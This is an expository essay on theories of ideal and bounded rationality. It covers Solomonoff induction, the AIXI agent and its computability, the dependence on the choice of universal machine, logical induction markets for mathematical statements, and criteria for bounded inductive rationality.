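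*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) showed that, in one important sense, no short program can capture most of the power of universal prediction. Legg measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point.

Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with nothing but 0s. But Legg found that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

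The proof uses the sequence built to defeat the predictor. The program that generates it is just the predictor plus a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. By assumption, the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Since it never learns this one, the sequence's complexity must be greater than n, and the predictor's complexity can be at most slightly lower than the sequence's. Random guessing doesn't help the predictor, because the program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one.

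Legg also proved that predictors of nearly this minimum size exist. Such a predictor stores the number of programs up to length n that produce output forever and uses this number to work out which programs to ignore, much as an agent could use a count of the programs that halt.

The result limits how elegant a general predictor can be, but the size it requires is small by modern standards. To learn every sequence that a one-megabyte program can generate, a predictor would have to be about a megabyte long. Nobody has a general way to find the information that belongs in that megabyte, and even with that information the computation would be hopelessly slow. The standard is also very demanding, because it gives sequences that nobody will ever encounter the same weight as those that matter. A fairly simple program might do well on the sequences that occur in practice. Still, any short, computable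 principle that replaces the uncomputable ideal will fail on some fairly simple sequences.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that comes closer to being computable. It includes all programs, even those that get stuck. A program can list them all, although it can't determine which ones will get stuck.

The method needs a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Feed it random bits, as if by tossing a coin, and let it treat them as a program. Solomonoff's probability for a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

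M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The chance of tossing any particular 10-bit program is 1/1024, and each extra bit halves it, so short programs count for much more than long ones.

Suppose the bits so far are 0101 and only two programs remain as candidates. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0s and 1s forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by 1s. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. When every program is included, the method learns quickly. On any sequence that a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity.

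M(x) is not computable, but a program can approximate it from below. It runs all programs in parallel and, whenever a program p prints x, adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). Predicting the next bit, however, requires the ratio of M(x1) to M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. The estimates of both numbers rise as the computation goes on, so the estimated ratio can move either way. The ratio is limit-computable, meaning that the program's successive guesses settle on the right value, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. Sterkenburg concludes that a more general version of Putnam's argument defeats Solomonoff's attempt to satisfy both conditions.

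### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to agents in 2000. At each step t his agent, AIXI, takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each series of percepts for any series of actions. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of all the environments that programs can describe:

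ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ), summed over all ν,

where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. It then chooses the action aₜ that maximises

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Here Σ(eₜ) is a sum over every percept that might come next, and max(aₜ₊₁) means that the agent will then take the best action. The discounts γ make distant rewards count for less. For an agent with no fixed lifetime, the last step m grows without limit.

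Suppose AIXI faces two levers and has only two hypotheses left about its environment. Under the first, a 10-bit program, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1. Under the second, a 12-bit program, pulling the right lever does. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left lever has an expected reward of 0.8. If AIXI pulls it and receives nothing, it rules out the first hypothesis and pulls the right lever from then on. AIXI's formula takes into account what the agent would learn from each pull.

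According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), other agents may earn more reward than AIXI in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward across all computable environments with these weights.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. If it were, there would be a computable environment that runs a copy of AIXI, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives a reward of 1 on every step once the agent does anything else. Let w be this environment's weight in AIXI's beliefs. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so in this environment it comes to expect almost no reward from continuing to match the copy. Doing something else has an expected reward of at least w, because the environment has predicted every percept correctly and so keeps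 its full weight. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it must do something else once it expects less than w from matching the copy. But the copy would make the same change, so AIXI can never differ from it, which is a contradiction.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Some uncomputable tasks are harder than others. One way to grade them uses an imaginary device, called a halting oracle, that answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts. A program with access to this oracle could solve any limit-computable task. The next level up requires a stronger oracle that also answers halting questions about programs that use the first one, and so on. Leike and Hutter used this scale to grade several versions of AIXI. The table gives the levels at which they showed that each agent can be found:

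| Agent with an unlimited future | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI with a revised definition of value | one level higher | limit-computable |
| AIXI as Hutter originally defined it | two levels higher | one level higher |

Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If an agent knew which computable environment it was in, and that its discounts were computable, it could compute a policy within any fixed margin of the best one.

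Ties between actions account for another level of incomputability. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program that computes both values more and more precisely can never confirm that they are equal. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Leike and Hutter show that this margin can shrink to zero over time, so the agent loses very little by settling for near-optimal actions.

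Hutter's original formula counted only the rewards in futures that go on forever, while the revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment ends. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and then nothing forever. The original agent would take the 0.01, but the revised agent takes the 1. Counting every reward also makes the agent's value easier to compute, because as long as no reward is negative, looking further ahead can never reduce the total.

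Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. The near-optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable. It corresponds to a program that anyone can interrupt at any time to get an action, and the action will be good if the program has run long enough.

Limit-computability is a weak requirement, however, because nobody can tell how long to wait for the right answer. Even the halting problem is limit-computable. A program can output "runs forever", run the program being tested, and switch its output to "halts" if that program ever stops. The output changes at most once and is eventually right, but someone who has watched for a century without seeing a change has learned very little about whether one is coming.

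Another way to approximate AIXI is to store its actions in a table. A companion paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), notes that a program can come as close as one likes to AIXI's expected reward by memorising its first k actions and doing anything afterwards. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the steps after the tenth carry only 1/1024 of the total weight. With four possible percepts at each step, a table for the first ten steps needs 349,525 entries. Such a program exists, but it would be useless after the tenth step, and there is no general procedure for filling in its table, just as there is none for filling in a table of answers to halting questions.

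*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to utility functions over whole histories. Even an agent with unlimited computing power may then have no best policy. Suppose only the first press of a button counts, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, so that events in the very distant future make almost no difference.

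Wyeth and Hutter also examine the probability that goes missing when some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions. Earlier authors had often treated it as the agent's chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead, and having the agent assume the worst about whatever those programs do not predict. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two approaches give a policy the same value. In other cases, assuming the worst can make the value easier to compute, because a program can approximate it from below. This doesn't by itself improve on the 2015 result, which already provided a limit-computable policy close to the optimum.

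### AIXItl

Hutter also proposed a version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run in principle. AIXItl puts a limit of l bits on the length of the programs it considers and a limit of t on the time each may take per step. Each candidate program must produce both an action and an estimate of how much reward it will earn. AIXItl works in two stages:

- Before it begins, it searches through all proofs up to some fixed length, and keeps the candidates for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their own reward.
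- At every step, it runs all the remaining candidates for up to t units of time each, and takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Without the proof requirement, AIXItl could select a worthless program that output an enormous reward estimate. Hutter showed that, judged by provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the limits t and l.

AIXItl needs a computation time of roughly t × 2^l per step, on top of the initial search for proofs. Suppose t is a millionth of a second and l is 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs of that length, and running them one after another would take about 4 × 10^16 years for a single action. *Unphysically large finite computer* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses AIXItl as an example of a finite computation that could never fit into our universe. Yudkowsky guesses that clever engineers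 might get 10^100 operations out of the universe. AIXItl would need more than that for one step if l were 333 bits.

The comparison with other agents therefore favors AIXItl. It matches every rival that uses at most t units of time per step, but it uses about 2^l times that much. Another program given that much time might do far better.

Abram Demski, who works on mathematical theories of agency, has complained that AIXItl forces an uncomputable ideal into a computable form. He contrasts it with logical induction, which was computable from the outset and addressed new problems about how a limited reasoner should improve. His criticism of the method seems right. AIXItl replaces the search over all programs with a search over all short programs, but provides no way to search well. AIXI's definition couldn't have provided one, because it ignores the agent's own computation. *From Grind to Grasp*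 (2026) points out that the ideal therefore leaves out how much computation an agent can avoid by reusing earlier results, which matters a great deal to any real agent.

In at least one sense, AIXItl approaches the ideal. Wyeth and Hutter remark that when a program can approach the value of AIXI's policies from below, this can help to show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the system in which it looks for proofs. But even if AIXItl converges in the limit, it may perform poorly at any size that is practical to run.

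### Agents that must predict each other

AIXI is also a poor model of an agent that interacts with others like itself. Its hypotheses cover environments that programs can describe, but no program can compute AIXI's own behaviour. When two AIXIs play a game, each one's hypotheses therefore generally don't include the other. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it requires a class of strategies that is wide enough to be interesting and still includes the best responses of players who believe that their opponents come from that class.

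*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) presents a general solution that relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. If a program asks the oracle what it is about to print and then prints the opposite, any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. When the oracle answers "1" half the time, the program also prints 1 half the time, so a probability of one half is correct.

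The random answers of such an oracle let players hold consistent beliefs about one another. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that suitable players approach a state in which none of them could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, even if they don't know the rules of the game at first. They also prove that these strategies are limit-computable, but the agents are still no closer to being programs that finish.

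AIXI is not the only possible ideal. It predicts its environment and then plans. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes another agent, AIQI, which directly predicts how much reward will follow from each action. The paper proves that AIQI eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible performance, provided that its initial beliefs give some weight to the truth.

### The choice of universal machine

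All of these definitions depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This choice matters little for prediction in the long run. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes the complexity of every sequence by at most the length of that program. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every universal machine.

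The choice of machine can matter enormously for AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter construct machines that make it behave absurdly. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, the wrong machine gives AIXI a strong initial belief that its environment will behave normally as long as it follows that policy, but will give it zero reward forever if it ever departs from it.

Suppose the threatening environment has 100 times the weight of AIXI's ordinary beliefs, and rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. If AIXI departs from the policy, its expected reward is at most 1/101, slightly less than 0.01. It will therefore obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Experience will never correct the belief, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions as long as AIXI obeys. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

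In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, such a prior could make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cared only about its next reward would avoid this problem, because threats about the future would not affect its choices.

Another of their machines makes an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent between all policies. In effect, it tosses a coin for each step and reverses the agent's action on heads. The environment then receives a random series of actions whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward.

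Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments, which bears on the claim that capable agents avoid dominated strategies. For any two policies that behave differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the first forever once they diverge and gives the second nothing. An agent can be dominated only relative to a narrower set of environments, or to some view about which ones are likely. In the taxi example, we took for granted that no hidden benefactor was rewarding round trips, so the traveller was clearly wasting money.

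A proposed measure of machine intelligence has the same problem. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest score if the evaluator sets the weights using the same universal machine that AIXI uses. With other choices of machine, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Ideal rationality would therefore be incompletely defined even with unlimited computing power.

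One response is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp tries actions in order to learn about its environment. The gap between its performance and the best possible performance, averaged over time, shrinks to zero whichever universal machine it uses. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a limit-computable agent of this kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true.

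Exploration can also be dangerous, because BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it already considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet the standard in a way that a designer would hardly consider a success, by falling into a trap that it can't escape and where no reward is available, since every policy is optimal there.

The alternative is to find a universal machine that is natural enough for everyone to accept. The dogmatic and indifferent machines are clearly contrived, and nothing in Leike and Hutter's proofs suggests that an ordinary programming language would make AIXI behave so badly. But it is difficult to define "natural". One suggestion is to require that the machine and a standard machine can each imitate the other with only a short translation program, but even a dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. If its prior keeps AIXI obedient to a policy whenever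 AIXI expects a reward above 0.01, the translation in one direction takes only 7 bits. The translation in the other direction takes little more than a description of the policy, which is short for a policy such as "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

Averaging over universal machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor that spreads its initial beliefs over many machines, and shows that this leads to the same class of initial beliefs as using a single machine. If some machines are better suited to learning, a theorist would still need a reason to give them more weight.

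*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the choice of reference machine matters little if everyone agrees on one that keeps the programs the theory relies on short. People could still write in whatever language they prefer and count the translation as part of what they already know. This is reasonable for prediction, where a few extra bits mean a few extra mistakes. But an agent may not be able to recover from even one mistake, so agreeing on a machine would not be enough to show that AIXI would act well with it.

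## Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics

AIXI is never unsure what a known program will print, because its definition treats every computation as already finished. A real program often has to act before its computations finish, but the probability axioms require logical omniscience, so they don't allow it to be unsure of the results. Philosophers have relaxed the axioms so that a limited reasoner can satisfy them. Logicians and computer scientists have since tried to work out which credences are good among those the relaxed axioms allow.

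### Relaxing the axioms

The number 8,051 is not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, so a coherent agent that knows the rules of arithmetic has a credence of 0 in the statement that it is prime. A person who has not found the factors might reasonably have a credence of 0.4. A bookmaker who has found them could then sell this person a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if 8,051 is prime, and would be certain to keep the money. By the usual standard of Dutch book arguments, the person is irrational, though the bookmaker's only advantage is knowing more arithmetic.

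In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Under his version of the axioms, people must be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is true. Their credences in two incompatible statements must add up in the usual way only if they know the statements are incompatible. The person in the example may therefore keep the credence of 0.4. They must also assign 0.6 to "8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself", because they know exactly one of the two statements is true. Once they multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, they must lower the first credence to 0.

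Hacking did not assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. Someone may know p, and know that p implies q, but not know q because they have never put the two together. Pettigrew later developed Hacking's approach into his rules for the student with the truth table.

In "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004), the logician Haim Gaifman tied the probability axioms to a finite collection of sentences instead of a person's knowledge. The agent's credences have to respect only proofs made up entirely of sentences in the collection. If such a proof leads from A to B, the agent must be at least as confident in B as in A. If every proof from A to B uses a sentence outside the collection, the agent may be less confident in B. As the collection grows, it contains more proofs, which further constrain the agent's credences.

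Both proposals explain how someone can be unsure about arithmetic without being irrational, but they give little guidance on how confident to be. About one in nine numbers near 8,000 is prime. Among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, about two in five are prime, so 0.4 is a sensible credence that such a number is prime for someone who has tried only those three divisors. Hacking's axioms would also allow 0.001 or 0.999. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) also objects that Hacking's proposal and others like it leave open what probability to assign before anyone has found a proof.

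### A market in mathematical statements

"Logical Induction" bases its proposal on betting against a bookmaker. A reasoner without logical omniscience cannot avoid losing to a bookmaker who knows more mathematics, so the paper requires only that the reasoner not lose without limit to any betting strategy that an efficient program could carry out.

In one setup, a reasoner writes down its credences every day while a slow theorem prover runs alongside it. By day n, for example, the prover might have proved every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence is the share's price, so at a credence of 0.75 anyone can buy or sell the share for 75 cents.

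A trader is a program that determines what to buy and sell each day from the prices up to and including that day. It must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰, which is a common definition of efficient computation.

To value a trader's shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling all statements true or false that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if two conditions hold:

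- There is a fixed amount that its losses never exceed, on any day and under any of the labellings that remain possible that day.
- There is no such limit on its gains.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover reaches this theorem on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9, which is the most it could ever lose. From day 10 on, all its shares are certain to be worth $1, and it gains another 50 cents every day. The trader exploits this reasoner, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

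Paying out on a share only when the prover reaches the statement would be simpler, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that prices would then measure the chance that a statement is provable rather than the chance that it is true. Valuing shares under every remaining labelling avoids this problem. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true but can never settle which. A trader that buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each pays $5 for shares worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

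### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program and prove that it is a logical inductor. Their method depends on a further rule that the size of a trader's order must vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

Suppose only two traders place orders on a statement with price p. One orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares and the other orders 20 × (0.3 − p), where a negative order is a sale. The orders cancel when p = 0.4, because the first trader buys two shares and the second sells two. If the statement turns out to be true, the first trader gains $1.20 and the second loses $1.20, while the reasoner breaks even. The second trader then has less to bet with, so the first has more influence on later prices.

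The full algorithm does something similar with a growing number of traders. Each day it takes these steps:

1. It adds another trader from a list of all the efficient ones.
2. It scales down any order that could take a trader's total losses beyond a set budget.
3. It merges all the orders into one, with less weight on traders further down the list.
4. It searches for prices at which the merged order would gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

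The merged orders can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so they can never gain more than $1 in total. The budgets and weights limit the traders' combined losses, so if any one trader's gains grew without limit, the merged orders' gains would too. Since those gains can't exceed $1, no trader can exploit these prices.

This procedure is computable, unlike the mixture over all computable predictors, because a program can list the efficient traders by running each candidate only up to a time limit.

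Continuity also deals with programs like R, which computed an agent's credence in what R would print and then did the opposite. Consider a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. If traders could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, there might be no stable price. But a trader whose orders vary continuously with the price can't respond very differently to 49.99 and 50.01 cents, so the algorithm can set a price close to 50. The next day, anyone can look up the old price and see whether the statement was true.

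### A distant digit of pi

For each day n, consider the statement that digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7. These statements are short, but by known methods each digit takes at least roughly ten times as much work to compute as the one before, so the theorem prover falls further and further behind. Suppose that no efficient strategy can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

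If the reasoner kept pricing each new statement at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each. It would pay out $1 on about one share in ten, so it would make an average profit of 5 cents per share. If the price were 8 cents, a buyer would make an average of 2 cents per share. To keep its risk bounded, the trader can hold only a limited number of unsettled shares at once, and it may have to wait an extremely long time for the prover to settle them. But the definition of exploitation puts no limit on how long a trader may take, so the prices of successive new statements must approach 10 cents.

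If the prover computes the digit and it is a 7, shares in that statement become worth $1. Their price must then rise towards $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying them for less than they are certain to pay. If it is any other digit, the shares become worthless and their price must fall towards zero. The reasoner therefore behaves much as a sensible person would, with a credence of about 10% that the digit is a 7 before the calculation and near certainty about the answer afterwards.

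The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes. On day 30, a logical inductor could assign 90% probability to the statement about digit 10³⁰. It also doesn't have to adjust that probability on the day the prover computes the digit.

### What the theorems guarantee, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties in the same way, by showing that a reasoner without the property would lose money to some trader. For instance, the price of every statement approaches a limit, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high.

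The settled prices satisfy all the probability axioms. They are $1 for every theorem and zero for every statement that the axioms of arithmetic refute, so they amount to the logical omniscience that no program can achieve. Therefore, no program can work out, for every statement, how long its price will take to come close to its settled value. A program that could do so could compute the settled prices to any accuracy, which the argument about R rules out.

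Even a much cruder program could be right in the limit. It could price every statement at $0 until the prover proves it and at $1 afterwards, and it would eventually be right about everything the prover can prove or refute. Logical inductors are more interesting because they learn patterns before the prover can confirm them.

Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but takes longer and longer to do so, and no general proof of this pattern exists. Running the program on any single input would prove that the output for that input is 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price on day n of the statement about the nth input approaches $1, even if the prover will not finish running the program on that input for billions of days. They compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier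 ones.

The same goes for relationships between statements. For large n, the prices on day n of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" for the nth input add up to about $1, even if the reasoner has no idea which is true. This coherence is useful because it holds among statements that nobody has yet settled.

The halting problem still limits what a logical inductor can learn. If an efficient method generates programs that all halt, the inductor will learn to expect each new one to halt. If the method generates programs that run forever, the inductor is guaranteed only to learn to expect them to run for a very long time.

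All these results guarantee that, for any margin of error, there is some day after which the prices stay within it, but they don't limit how late that day may be. A designer who wanted a reasoner to be within 1% by next year could not tell from the theorems whether it would be.

The calibration results also require the proportion of true statements to converge. Roughly, if it converges among statements that a logical inductor prices near 80 cents, about 80% of them turn out to be true. The proportion may never converge, even if the reasoner prices the statements as well as it can. Suppose the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and everything in a group is true if some distant digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digit should price them all at 50 cents. But each group is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined.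 At the end of any large group, at least 90% of the statements so far will have been true, or at least 90% will have been false, so the reasoner will look badly calibrated.

The final price of a statement that nobody can prove or refute is strictly between zero and $1. A trader with $1 could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, without spending more than its dollar. If the price kept falling towards zero, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, and each would be worth $1 if the statement were true, which no proof can rule out. For similar reasons, the final prices give any sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it.

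Because of this caution, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, its price will settle somewhere below $1, even though a program could check even numbers forever without finding an exception. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's credence in such a claim should approach certainty as it confirms each case in turn. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved that no method a program can approximate will meet this condition while also avoiding unjustified certainty and satisfying a weak form of coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's condition.

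A theorem shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. Even replacing its prices for the first trillion days with nonsense would not disqualify it, since traders can make only a limited profit in that time. No finite record of a reasoner's credences can therefore show whether it is a logical inductor, so the criterion cannot be used to test a system today. An evaluator would need a measure of how incoherent the system's beliefs are at one moment.

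### The cost of finding prices

The algorithm is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and admit that it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how quickly its prices converge.

The search for prices is one reason. Suppose the merged order on some day involves only 20 statements, and the algorithm tries every combination of prices in whole cents. There are 101²⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁰, and it would have to check each one against up to 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of labelling the statements true or false. Within a few weeks, whole cents would also be far too coarse to keep the gain within the permitted limit. A designer could reduce each day's computation by adding traders more slowly, but the reasoner would then take more days to learn the patterns that the later traders could have exploited.

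According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need for a particular task. The paper suggests improving the theory in both respects, because a theory that could predict the results of machine learning experiments would remove the need to run them.

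### From belief to choice

A logical inductor only forms beliefs. It doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about, and it doesn't act. Scott Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that the obvious way to build an agent from one, maximising expected utility using the inductor's probabilities, has a problem with actions the agent doesn't take.

Suppose that a left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and a right lever always gives 0.9, but the agent believes that the right lever gives nothing. It will always pull the left one. Bets on what the right lever would have given are never settled, because the agent never pulls it, so no trader can make money by correcting the mistake. An agent that sometimes acted at random would discover the mistake. But Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not think a theory of rationality should require agents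 to randomise, and propose a criterion that makes the agent test its options deliberately.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The criterion has two parts:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
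- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total by which these tests fall short of the promises grows without limit.

An agent that always pulls the left lever and estimates 0.5 satisfies the first part of the criterion. But one hypothesis recommends the right lever and promises 0.9. When the agent tests this hypothesis, it receives the promised 0.9, so it has no grounds to keep rejecting it. Its estimates must therefore rise to at least 0.9. The first part of the criterion then requires the agent to earn that much on average, which it can do only by pulling the right lever almost every time.

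If the right lever actually pays 0.3, each test falls 0.6 short of the promise. The agent can never stop testing, but it can test less and less often. If it tests the hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 tests in the first million rounds. Each test earns 0.2 less than pulling the left lever would, for a total loss of 4.

These tests are safe because the theory assumes that there is always another decision and requires the agent to maximise only its current reward. If a test led to a future in which no option gave any reward, the agent could still satisfy both parts of the criterion. Like BayesExp, an agent that can do itself permanent harm would need some other reason to avoid such a test.

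Oesterheld and colleagues also apply the criterion to digits of pi. In each round, the agent can take a known amount x or bet on a distant binary digit, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Taking x always yields x, so a hypothesis that recommends it and promises x is always accurate, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays more on average than hypotheses promise when they recommend it and promise slightly less than 0.5, so the agent's estimate must also approach at least 0.5.

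If x alternates between 0.4 and 0.7, the agent must earn an average of at least 0.6. Always taking x would earn 0.55, and always betting would earn 0.5, so the agent must eventually learn to bet when x is 0.4 and take x when it is 0.7.

More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward, it will come to earn at least that much on average. In the long run, this protects it from schemes like the taxi rides. The criterion puts much weaker limits on how two such agents will treat each other. They may settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, they can learn to cooperate, but the criterion doesn't ensure that they will.

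An agent can satisfy the criterion by holding an auction among its hypotheses each round. Each hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises, if it has enough money. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. The agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance so that these can be tried again. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, but the total handed out per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run.

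This takes much less computation than logical induction. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that limit as the rounds go on. The same limit isn't enough, because a hypothesis could then run a copy of the agent, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so it would never have grounds to reject it.

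Learning can still take an extremely long time. Oesterheld and colleagues give 1/(n × i²) as an example of a suitable allowance for hypothesis i in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the left lever and always bids 0.5, while the hundredth is the only one to recommend the right lever. The hundredth could not afford to outbid the first until about round 10²¹⁷¹. Replacing n with its square root would reduce this to about round six million, but the agent would also spend more rounds testing hypotheses that overestimate their rewards. The theory permits either allowance and provides no way to choose between them for an agent with a limited life.

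### Whether this makes rationality bounded

Demski argues that the main contribution of logical induction was to make rationality more bounded. It is entirely about agents with limited computing power, and it describes rationality as a way of improving rather than an ideal that the agent approaches. He accepts that it still requires massive computing power, and explains that researchers started from idealised rationality and tried to make it more realistic.

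Logical induction addresses a problem that the older theory could not express. It explains why an agent should assign 10% rather than 90% credence to a particular value for a digit it has not yet calculated. But its limits on computation apply mainly to the traders. The reasoner can take as long as it likes each day, and it needs far more time than the traders whose bets it has to withstand. A designer usually has the opposite problem of getting the best performance from a fixed amount of computing power.

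Oesterheld and colleagues come closer to the problem designers face, since their agent needs little more time than its hypotheses do. But they say no theory could explain how to make the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, or what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. They instead describe an agent that learns to do well in the limit, and leave open whether their theory can help anyone build better systems.

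## Choosing the best program for a given machine

A designer usually has a particular computer and wants the best agent that can run on it. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed this as the goal of AI research in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Theorists had been trying to specify the best action, which a real program often can't find in time. Russell and Subramanian thought theorists should look for the best program instead, and called an agent that runs such a program bounded-optimal. Eric Horvitz had already used "bounded optimality" in 1987 to mean making the best use of limited resources for reasoning.

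### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compared four properties that a designer might want an agent to have:

- Perfect rationality: at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually works out which action was best when it started thinking.
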